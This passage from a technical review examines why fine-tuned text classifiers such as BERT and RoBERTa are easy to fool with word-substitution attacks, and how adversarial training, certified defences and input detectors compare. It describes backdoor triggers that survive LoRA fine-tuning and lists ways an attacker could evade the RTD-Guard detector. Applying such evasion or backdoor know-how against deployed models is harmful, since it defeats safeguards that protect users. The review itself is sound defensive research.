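| Prompt-based, three templates | 82.1 → 40.8 | 94.2 → 48.4 |
| Prompt-based, four templates | 82.0 → 42.9 | 94.3 → 51.4 |
| Four templates, four answer words per class | 81.6 → 46.1 | 93.6 → 54.0 |

Clean accuracy barely differs between the versions, so their accuracy under attack can be compared directly. On BoolQ, each of the first three repairs raised it by 8 to 9 points, several times the variation between runs. Results under TextBugger were similar, with 38.3% for the standard head and about 46% for each repair. On AG News, the gains under TextFooler were only about 4 points. The paper describes the first two repairs as about 8 points more robust on average, which fits BoolQ but not AG News.

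The fourth repair is harder to interpret. It scored lower than a fitted head without the large layer, as expected if random weights do harm. But it beat the standard head by almost 6 points on BoolQ, even though both have the same large random layer. That layer scrambles the vectors before they reach the output layer, so fitting the output layer in advance shouldn't help much. The number of random weights therefore can't be the whole explanation.

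The BERT results also suggest that removing only the large layer would miss much of the available gain. BERT's standard head in these experiments was already small, yet TextFooler reduced its accuracy on AG News from 93.7% to 37.5%. Prompt-based fine-tuning with four templates raised accuracy under attack to 46.3%.

### Does the pre-training task matter?

On BoolQ, prompt-based fine-tuning with one template did no better than repairing the head. The 35.9% in the table is for "I think ___", the weakest of the four templates. The other three scored between 36.1% and 38.5%, and the average of all four was 37.2%, similar to the repaired heads. Even the meaningless template "Ruby emerald ___" reached 36.8%. If keeping the pre-training task had a large effect of its own, these classifiers should have outperformed the ones with repaired heads.

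Using all four templates together raised accuracy to 42.9%, more than 4 points above the best single template. Averaging therefore explains much of the further gain on BoolQ. It forces the attacker to find edits that work against several templates at once. For example, "true" might outscore "false" by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5 with the four templates. An edit that lowers the first margin to −1.0 would flip a classifier that used only that template, but the average margin would still be +0.75.

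Raman and colleagues also trained the model on all four templates, so some of the gain may come from more varied training. Nobody has tried averaging several repaired heads in the same way, which would be the fair comparison. Classifying with four templates also takes about 45% longer than with one.

The results on AG News give the mismatch explanation more support. One template reached 48.6%, compared with 46.5% to 47.2% for the first three repairs. But these results varied by one or two points between runs, and under TextBugger one template scored almost the same as the best repaired head (67.3% and 67.2%). Keeping the pre-training task may help a little on this dataset.

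Two further tests in the paper don't settle the matter:

- In a network without pre-training, the prompt-based method lost its advantage. Raman and colleagues take this as evidence that the pre-training task matters. However, replacing a random head with another random layer shouldn't help either, so both explanations predict this result.
- Replacing the answer words "true" and "false" with names such as "jack" and "john" lowered accuracy under attack by less than a point, from 42.9% to 42.1%. Unused vocabulary entries, which have no learned meaning, still reached 41.2%. The paper points out that these entries add about as many new weights as the smaller head, which scored only 37.4%, and credits the difference to the pre-training task. But the versions with unusual answer words apparently used four templates and the smaller head used none, so averaging could explain it.

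The best version in the table still loses about 35 points under TextFooler on BoolQ, compared with 52 for the standard head. Changing the head, the format and the number of templates together removes about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss comes from the altered texts themselves, on which people also make more mistakes.

### How a random head can distort good features

Training soon overwrites a head's random starting values, so it isn't obvious why they matter. The usual explanation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied image classifiers on unfamiliar images, without an attacker. In place of the pre-trained model, they used the same network with its weights frozen and a linear head fitted to it.

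They analyse a simplified network, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns the input into features and the vector v is the head. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, each training step changes B by an amount proportional to

v (Y − XBᵀv)ᵀ X

Every such change is a combination of training inputs, so the features change only in directions that occur in the training data. The head changes at the same time to suit the new features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

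In an invented example with two inputs, the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pre-training has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so a head of 2 would give the correct output. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Fine-tuning starts with a head of 0 and takes very small steps, which increase the head and the feature's weight on x₁ together. Training ends when their product is 2, with a head of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂.

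| Method | Resulting classifier | Error on training data | Error when only x₂ varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen feature, fitted head | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | None | None |
| Fine-tuning from a head of 0 | 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ | None | 0.75x₂ |
| Head fitted first, then fine-tuning | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | None | None |

In the last row, the head is already right when fine-tuning starts, so there is no error to correct and the feature doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this in a simplified setting with perfect pre-trained features. They show that fine-tuning from a random head always leaves some error on unfamiliar data, while fine-tuning from a fitted head leaves none.

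The theory may extend to word substitutions, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test this. If x₁ stands for praise that is common in the training reviews and x₂ for rarer synonyms, the fine-tuned classifier would give the synonyms too little weight. An attacker could exploit this by swapping a common word for a rare one.

Their experiments used ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, such as drawings for training and photographs for testing. The average accuracies were:

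| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Frozen network, fitted head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head fitted first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on the unfamiliar images, compared with 67.1% for the frozen network, even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate for both by accuracy on those images.

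They also measured how far the features moved on one dataset. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The theory predicts that features move further for familiar images, but the difference is small, so real networks don't divide neatly into directions that change and directions that don't. Fitting the head first reduced both distances to around 0.001.

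The theory assumes a large difference between training and test data. On two test sets designed to closely resemble the training images, full fine-tuning did better than the frozen network. A review with two changed words also closely resembles the training reviews, so the theory may not apply to it.

The evidence from text is mixed. Fitting the head first gained 9 points under TextFooler on BoolQ, as the theory would suggest, but it made little difference on unfamiliar data, the case the theory addresses. Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from one of five sentiment datasets and tested it on the other four. Across all 20 training and test pairs, the standard head averaged 86.7% and the head fitted first averaged 87.4%.

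### Which layers change

If fine-tuning distorts a model's features, the distortion should be visible in the model's internal vectors. Neerudu and colleagues compared the vectors of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 before and after fine-tuning. This comparison requires no labels from the pre-trained model. They averaged the token vectors of each of 100 sentences at the input layer and at all 12 layers above it.

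They compared the two versions of each layer with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X hold the 100 sentence vectors before fine-tuning and Y those afterwards. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of how similar each sentence is to every other sentence. Then

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how well two such tables agree. It centres them, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. A CKA of 1 means that the layer has kept the relative arrangement of the sentences, and 0 means that none of it remains. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change CKA, which makes sense because a rotation loses no information.

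On most tasks, CKA fell slowly through the early layers and more steeply in the later ones. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fewer of its layers changed much. Both models changed least on RTE and WNLI, two of the smallest GLUE datasets, perhaps because smaller datasets mean fewer training steps.

Any successful fine-tuning should change the later layers, because they previously helped the model predict words and now have to separate classes. The change therefore isn't necessarily damage. To link it to vulnerability, researchers would have to show that classifiers whose later layers change more are also easier to fool.

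The available figures don't support the idea that a model becomes less robust the more fine-tuning changes it. GPT-2's CKA values were mostly higher than BERT's, so fine-tuning changed it less overall. Yet when Raman and colleagues tested both models on AG News, GPT-2 scored ten points lower than BERT under TextFooler. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to refute the idea.

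Neerudu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on texts altered in eight ways, none of them chosen by an attacker. Dropping nouns, for example, left BERT with 92% of its original accuracy on film-review sentences. On the same task, the TextFooler attack left Raman and colleagues' BERT with only 42%. Robustness to the eight changes is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

A better test would compare the standard head with the two repaired ones, the smaller head and the head fitted first. Researchers could measure CKA for each version and check whether those that are harder to fool have also changed less. Kumar and colleagues' measurements on images make that likely for the head fitted first, but nobody has reported these measurements for text classifiers under attack.

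### Shortcuts in small datasets

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Small datasets contain many shortcuts by chance. If a word unrelated to sentiment appears in five reviews of a balanced training set, the probability that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. Among 1,000 such words, about 60 would look like perfect predictors. If each word appeared in 50 reviews, almost certainly none would.

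An attacker can easily fool a classifier that relies on such a word by replacing the word without changing the opinion. TextFooler's first step, deleting each word in turn, would find it quickly. Other shortcuts come from how people collected the data, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove them. Pal and Tople's fake-news detector, for example, had learned that short articles are usually fake, so cutting real articles short was enough to make it reject most of them.

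It is less clear how much shortcuts contribute to ordinary word-substitution attacks. Han and colleagues suggest that updating the whole model makes it overfit the task, so that small changes to the input greatly affect its prediction, but they don't test this explanation separately. Image classifiers offer an analogy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy under attack on one dataset rose to about 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 10%. They attribute the fall to the model learning features that predict the label but are easy to disturb.

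Shortcuts in the training data cannot alone explain the BoolQ results. Every version of the head had the same training data, including any shortcuts in it, but accuracy under attack ranged from 28% to 46%. Shortcuts could still play a part if a random head makes the model more likely to learn them.

The amount of training data also matters less than the fine-tuning method, so a shortage of examples isn't the main reason standard fine-tuning is less robust. On AG News, prompt-based fine-tuning with 5% of the training examples was about as robust as standard fine-tuning with all of them. On BoolQ, Raman and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that, among classifiers with the same clean accuracy, the prompt-based ones were harder to fool.

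To test this directly, researchers could remove a known shortcut from the training data, for example by balancing article lengths between real and fake news. They could then run the same attack on classifiers trained with and without the shortcut.

### Does training fewer weights preserve robustness?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves nearly all the pre-trained weights unchanged. If changing those weights causes the weakness, these methods should produce more robust classifiers than full fine-tuning does. Two experiments with the same attack and sentiment task support opposite conclusions.

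Han and colleagues attacked BERT with PWWS on SST-2, and the attack succeeded less often with adapters than with full fine-tuning. They report this result only as a plot, for one attack and one task. The plot shows the attack's success rate after different amounts of additional pre-training on the task's texts. Both versions received this pre-training, so its benefit alone can't explain the difference, though adapters might make better use of it.

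Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, found the reverse with another method, prefix-tuning. It freezes the model and trains a few artificial token vectors, which the model processes before the text in every layer. They used ten tokens with a medium-sized GPT-2. The trained prefix takes up 2 megabytes, compared with 725 for a fully fine-tuned copy. The table gives percent accuracy on SST-2.

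| Attack | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| PWWS | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| Look-alike characters (VIPER) | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Paraphrases (SCPN) | 30.2 | 31.6 |
| TextBugger | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| Universal trigger | 23.9 | 5.1 |

Prefix-tuning was less robust under four of the five attacks, and level or slightly ahead under the fifth. This is evidence against most of the explanations above, which imply that prefix-tuning should have been the more robust of the two. It left the pre-trained weights unchanged, and because GPT-2 gave its answer by predicting the next word, it also kept the pre-training task and needed no randomly initialized head.

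Yang and Liu suggest that a prefix is hard to train because it has so few weights. They needed 100 passes over the data, compared with nine for full fine-tuning, and the long training may have encouraged overfitting. The result under the universal trigger may have a simpler cause. A few trained vectors at the start of the input control a prefix-tuned classifier. The trigger is a few chosen words in almost the same place, so it may interfere with those vectors directly.

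Like adapters, a prefix changes the vectors inside the frozen network, so the features can still differ greatly from those of the pre-trained model. Measuring CKA for these methods would show how much they differ.

Other results confirm that classifiers with few trained weights remain vulnerable. In *Adapters Mixup*, Nguyen and Le (2024) trained RoBERTa with adapters on five GLUE tasks, and word-based attacks reduced its average accuracy from 91.7% to 49.7%. They give no corresponding figure for full fine-tuning. Turbal and colleagues got mixed results with LoRA when they tested a second round of fine-tuning.

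Cohen, Simai and Shaham (June 2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More as evidence that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning, but they give no figures from it. They also measured how much each method gains from adversarial training. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on a small part of Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, and tested it on clean texts and on texts with replaced, deleted or swapped words. The table shows the gains in percentage points of accuracy. BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output.

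| Test texts | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | BitFit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| Replaced words | 0.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| Deleted words | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| Swapped words | 0.8 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 17.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 19.6 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works better when it can change only a few weights, and that full fine-tuning tends to overfit the adversarial examples. Another possible interpretation is that the extra training mainly helped LoRA learn the task. With every method, clean accuracy rose more than accuracy on the altered texts, so the gap between the two grew.

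LoRA struggles when data is scarce. In another of their experiments, BERT with LoRA reached 91.6% on clean texts when trained on all of Banking77, but only 36.3% when trained on 5% of it. Adapters reached 58.7% with the same 5%. A method that has barely learned the task can gain much more from any improvement in training.

The experiment also doesn't show which method is the most robust. The table reports gains, not final accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have gained little because its accuracy was already high. No attacker chose the altered words, either. LoRA's large gains are therefore encouraging for developers with little data and noisy inputs, but they aren't evidence that LoRA resists TextFooler.

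Freezing the pre-trained weights, as LoRA does, can also preserve their flaws. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested models in which an attacker had planted a backdoor before fine-tuning. In one BERT experiment on SST-2, the trigger still worked 78% of the time after full fine-tuning and almost 100% of the time after LoRA. On a dataset of customer reviews, the figures were 43% and 93%. A developer who can't verify where a pre-trained model came from therefore takes a greater risk with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though neither method reliably removes a backdoor.

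## Can adversarial training during fine-tuning make up the loss?

Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool with the kind of edits it trained on, but it helps less against other attacks. In one experiment with BERT on film reviews, it raised accuracy under attack from 38% to 75% and lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews by about 15 points. The experiments compare adversarial training with standard fine-tuning and don't measure how robust the pre-trained model was, so they can't show whether adversarial training restores the robustness that fine-tuning lost.

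### Training against the worst case

Standard fine-tuning looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training texts small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most damaging permitted change to each text:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{x̂ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x̂), y) ]

Here x is a training text, y its label, f_θ the classifier and B(x) the set of permitted versions of x. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the texts it produces. The attack used in training only approximates the maximum, so the classifier may still be vulnerable to an attack that searches better.

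One form of adversarial training for text uses examples in which some words have been substituted. In the simplest version, the developer attacks a normally fine-tuned classifier once and adds the altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Because the attack was aimed at the old weights, these texts may become less effective as the weights change. Repeating the attack throughout training solves this problem but takes far more computation, so Yoo and Qi built a faster attack, A2T.

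The other common method is to perturb the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient gives that direction, so no synonym search is needed, but the perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to real text.

### FreeLB and SMART

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, perturb the embeddings X of a text by an amount δ whose size may not exceed ε. For each batch of training texts, FreeLB does the following:

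1. It starts with a small random δ.
2. It runs the classifier on X + δ and computes the gradient of the loss, both for the weights and for δ.
3. It moves δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks δ if it has become larger than ε.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them K times, then updates the weights once, using the average of the K weight gradients.

An older method, projected gradient descent (PGD), also takes K steps but trains only on the final δ. FreeLB uses the gradients from every step, which it has to compute anyway. FreeLB still needs K passes through the network, while standard training needs one. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that used FreeLB with a smaller model but stopped using it with a larger one, because a method that needed less computation had given the same score.

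Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, an adversarial training method, to improve accuracy on ordinary texts rather than to defend against attacks. It raised BERT-base's average GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, also perturb embeddings, but they penalise any change in the output, whether or not the output was correct. SMART adds this term to the ordinary loss:

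λ × average over texts of max_{‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε} [ KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) ]

Here x and x̃ are the original and perturbed embeddings, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ.

SMART also penalises updates that change the model's outputs on the training texts too much. Jiang and colleagues argue that this helps the model retain what it learned in pre-training. However, the penalty compares the model with its own recent versions rather than the pre-trained model, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. With both parts of SMART, BERT-base's accuracy on the small entailment dataset RTE rose from 63.5% to 71.2%.

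In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how well such methods protect against word substitutions. They fine-tuned BERT with each method and attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with TextFooler, which could change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review. The table gives percent accuracy before and after the attack. ASCC falls between the two forms of adversarial training because it perturbs a word's vector, but only to weighted averages of its synonyms' vectors.

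| Training method | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5 → 19.1 | 92.1 → 10.3 |
| Altered texts added to the data | 94.4 → 38.6 | 91.9 → 19.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 → 28.2 | 87.8 → 19.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 → 31.6 | 93.0 → 29.4 |
| FreeLB without the size limit (FreeLB++) | 95.1 → 51.5 | 93.2 → 45.3 |

FreeLB++ did best on both datasets and slightly raised clean accuracy. Perturbing embeddings is strictly stronger than editing text only if the permitted perturbations are large enough to reach the vectors of other words, and FreeLB's usual limit is probably too small. Zhu and colleagues had argued that perturbing embeddings is strictly stronger because it can change vectors in ways that no word can. The advantage of FreeLB++ also depends on the attack, and on AG News it scored 41.8% under BERT-Attack, slightly below ordinary FreeLB's 43.9%.

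### Does adversarial fine-tuning forget what the model knew?

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget useful features from pre-training. They give two reasons. Altered texts differ from those the model saw in pre-training, so adapting to them moves the weights further from their pre-trained values. Adversarial fine-tuning also needs several times more training, which gives the weights longer to drift.

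Their measurements on IMDB confirm that the fine-tuned weights kept moving away from the pre-trained weights during adversarial fine-tuning, and that they moved further when training put more emphasis on robustness. But the models that moved further were also more robust, so distance alone can't be what makes a classifier weak. The argument has to be that these models would have been even more robust if they had kept more of the pre-trained features.

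To test this, Dong and colleagues developed Robust Informative Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. Let S be the features that the fine-tuned model computes from a text, T the features that a frozen copy of the pre-trained model computes, and Y the label. RIFT tries to maximise

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The term I(S; Y) rewards features that predict the label. I(S; T | Y) rewards features that still predict the pre-trained ones among texts with the same label.

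Neither term is easy to compute, so RIFT minimises a loss with two parts, L_task + α L_info. The first part is

L_task = E[ −log q(y | x) + β KL( q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x̂) ) ]

where q gives the class probabilities and x̂ is the altered version of x. This asks for the right label on the original text and similar probabilities on the altered one. The weight β was 10 on IMDB. To find x̂, the program looks for the permitted change that shifts the probabilities most, without using the label.

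The second part works like a matching exercise. The program takes N training texts with the same label and computes the pre-trained features tⱼ of each original and the fine-tuned features ŝᵢ of each altered version. The model then has to match each altered text to its own original:

L_info = −E[ log ( exp f_y(ŝᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f_y(ŝᵢ, tⱼ) ) ] − log N

The score f_y measures how similar two sets of features are after small trainable networks transform them. If the fine-tuned model kept only the label, all N originals would look equally likely and it could only guess. To do better, it has to keep other information that the pre-trained model extracts, despite the altered words.

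Matching within each class avoids a conflict with the classification task. Matching across all texts at once would spread them over the whole feature space, while classification requires grouping them by label. When Dong and colleagues matched across all texts on IMDB, BERT's accuracy under a genetic attack was 76.1%, compared with 77.2% when they matched within classes.

The experiments compared RIFT with standard fine-tuning and with ASCC, an ordinary form of adversarial fine-tuning. The attacks were PWWS and a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 and up to 40 rounds. The table shows percent accuracy on IMDB, and the share kept is for the genetic attack.

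| Model and training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 41% |
| BERT, adversarial | 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 96% |
| BERT, RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 99% |
| RoBERTa, standard | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 | 44% |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, RIFT | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 87% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from adversarial training. Under the genetic attack, it added 36.7 points for BERT, and using RIFT to retain pre-trained features added another 2.4. For RoBERTa, the gains were 28.2 and 3.2 points. On SNLI, a three-class entailment dataset, BERT rose from 40.1% to 75.7% with adversarial training and to 77.5% with RIFT.

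RIFT's extra gain for RoBERTa apparently came from making the classifier better at the task, and may not reflect greater resistance to attack. RoBERTa's clean accuracy rose by 4.1 points, more than its accuracy under attack, and the share of its correct answers that survived the attack stayed about the same. For BERT, clean accuracy barely changed and that share rose slightly, so the retained features may have helped against the attack itself.

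The paper gives two figures for the clean accuracy of adversarially trained BERT, 78.1% and 74.6%. The table above uses the higher one because the lower one would mean that the classifier was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean text.

Simpler ways of staying close to the pre-trained model worked less well than RIFT. Penalising the distance between the old and new weights lowered BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack to 73.9%. Randomly resetting weights to their pre-trained values during training, a method called Mixout, raised it to 75.4%. Dong and colleagues point out that the distance between weights is a poor measure of how differently two models behave. This could explain why RIFT, which compares features, worked better. Forgetting therefore seems to be a real but minor problem in these experiments.

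The loss of clean accuracy is a bigger problem for a developer. Adversarially trained BERT got about 22% of ordinary reviews wrong, three times as many as standard BERT. If all errors are equally serious, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than 29% of incoming texts. Dong and colleagues chose their settings for the best accuracy under attack, so milder settings might reduce clean accuracy less.

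### Attacks that were not part of the training

Dong and colleagues' attacks took replacement words from the same list of substitutes used in training, but a real attacker can choose another list. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by training ASCC on AG News once with the attacker's synonym list and once with a different one. Accuracy under TextFooler was 39.0% with the attacker's list and 28.2% with the different one, compared with 19.1% for standard fine-tuning. About half of the gain therefore depended on training with the attacker's list.

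Training on misspellings also helps mainly against misspellings. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned DeBERTa on short film reviews and added texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 19.5%, a much smaller gain than in Li and colleagues' tests. Raina and colleagues used the attacks' default settings, with no special cap on changed words, so the attacks could change more of each text.

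In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested transfer between attacks more widely. Their models score texts instead of classifying them. One is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They fine-tuned it from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a new output layer. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage without lowering its score.

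The table shows results for rerankers. For word-swap attacks, it gives the average number of steps the attacker needed, counting failed attacks as 512, so higher is better. For inserted sentences, it gives the share that raised the passage's score, so lower is better.

| Training against | Swaps chosen by gradient (HotFlip) | Swaps proposed by a masked-word model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
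| Nothing (standard fine-tuning) | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Simple character and word edits | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings (PGD) | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker against one kind of swap helped against the other, but hardly changed the effect of inserted sentences. Training it on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness but made it slightly easier to fool with swaps. For reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, training on inserted text also helped against swaps, raising the number of HotFlip steps from 94 to 142.

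Combining the methods gave the broadest protection and slightly improved the reranker's performance on ordinary searches, but the HotFlip attack still succeeded against that reranker 94.5% of the time. Tamber and colleagues gave the attacker up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, far more than TextFooler uses, so this success rate isn't comparable with those for classifiers. An irrelevant passage might also have become somewhat relevant after a hundred edits.

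These results suggest that a classifier trained against synonym swaps may remain vulnerable to suffix attacks, which also insert text. This is an inference from scoring models, because Tamber and colleagues did not attack any classifiers.

### Robustness that disappears under a better attack

Some training methods make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. For example, if a classifier's confidence is almost 100% for every text, the changes in confidence that guide TextFooler and similar attacks become too small to use.

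Raina and colleagues demonstrated this without any training, by changing the temperature T in the softmax over the class scores l₁, l₂, …:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

The softmax temperature T is normally 1. A very low T pushes the highest probability towards 100% without changing which class the model predicts. Lowering T this way raised the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned DeBERTa under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to 54.4%. An attacker can undo this gain by choosing a T that gives less extreme probabilities, using them to search for adversarial examples, and submitting those examples to the original classifier. Accuracy then returned to 17.8%.

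The same thing can happen by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that rescales gradients during training, reached 56.5% under TextFooler but fell to 18.4% after temperature correction. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend this correction in every robustness test. Dong and colleagues don't report results with it, so it is unclear whether overconfidence contributed to their gains.

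Raising the temperature during training, instead of lowering it afterwards, produced a smaller gain that remained after the correction. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence proves that no permitted edit can change the label a classifier gives to a particular text. The proof covers every attack that uses only permitted edits, including attacks not yet invented, but it doesn't show that the label is correct.

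*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range of possible values for every number in the network, given the permitted substitutes for each word. If the label stays right even at the worst end of the final range, no combination of substitutes can change it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) checked permitted changes exhaustively and found that adversarial training left weaknesses, while networks trained with interval bounds did best. Interval bound propagation doesn't scale to BERT. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to prove anything.

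Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It classifies many random versions of a text, for example with most of the words hidden, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes d words affects only the versions in which at least one of those words is visible. If the text has n words and each version shows s of them, the share of affected versions is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

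where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, use this quantity with an extra factor for versions that fill the gaps with similar words. Without that factor, a two-class label is safe if p − Δ > 0.5, where p is the share of versions that get this label.

Suppose a review has 20 words, each version shows four of them, and p is 0.9. Changing two words affects 37% of the versions, so the label is safe (0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53). Changing three affects 51%, and the guarantee fails. If each version showed ten words, changing one would affect half the versions, and the method couldn't guarantee anything. The classifier therefore has to recognise the class from a small part of the text, which lowers its accuracy. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

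Li and colleagues' benchmark shows this trade-off for RanMASK, a smoothing method, on AG News. Hiding 5% of the words left clean accuracy at 94.5%, but accuracy under the TextFooler attack was only 21.5%, close to standard fine-tuning. Hiding 90% raised accuracy under attack to 37.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 91.7%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a much larger drop for SAFER, which smooths over synonyms. SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper's own method could certify 76.45% of IMDB reviews against its list of substitutions.

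*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of hiding them, which extends the guarantee to inserted and deleted words. It deletes more from long texts because they remain recognisable with fewer of their words. A guarantee against three edits still doesn't cover a ten-token suffix, and would also force the classifier to keep its label when a single edit turns "good" into "bad".

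### A detector beside the classifier

A developer can also leave the classifier alone and screen its inputs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, do this with ELECTRA, whose pre-training taught it to spot replaced words. They use it without fine-tuning, so its pre-trained ability remains intact whatever happened to the classifier. The detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates for each token how likely it is to be a replacement.
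2. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks.
4. It flags the text if the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

In one news item, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed its label from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. After masking, the classifier gave science and technology a probability of 0.96. A few masks usually make little difference to an unaltered text, so the detector would flag this one.

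The detector was tested on texts that four word-substitution attacks had altered to fool a fine-tuned BERT. With the threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts, it caught 96% to 100% of the altered ones on all three datasets. It did well even against BAE, whose replacements fit the context. That makes sense, because ELECTRA's pre-training also used replacements from a masked-word model.

False alarms could still be a problem. If 1% of incoming texts are adversarial and the detector flags 10% of the others, only about one flagged text in eleven is an attack. Checking 2,444 news items took 35 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the classifier alone.

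The tests assume that the attacker can query the classifier but doesn't take the detector into account. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker who knows about the detector could run it too, and would have several options:

- reject any replacement that ELECTRA finds suspicious, and keep searching for one that it accepts
- add odd but harmless words elsewhere in the text, so that the five masks fall on those
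- continue making changes after the label flips, so that masking five tokens no longer lowers the classifier's confidence by much

Each option makes the search harder and may lower the attack's success rate. *RTD-Guard* reports no tests of them, so its detection rates apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

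## Are larger fine-tuned classifiers more robust?

Larger fine-tuned classifiers are usually somewhat harder to fool, but not always. On film reviews, a suffix attack fooled the smallest classifier in the main experiment almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another that was 54 times smaller. Adversarial training improves robustness with far less compute than increasing model size does. These experiments compare fine-tuned classifiers only with each other, not with a pre-trained model or a substitute for one, so they can't show whether fine-tuning does less harm to a large model than to a small one.

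### Ten sizes of one model

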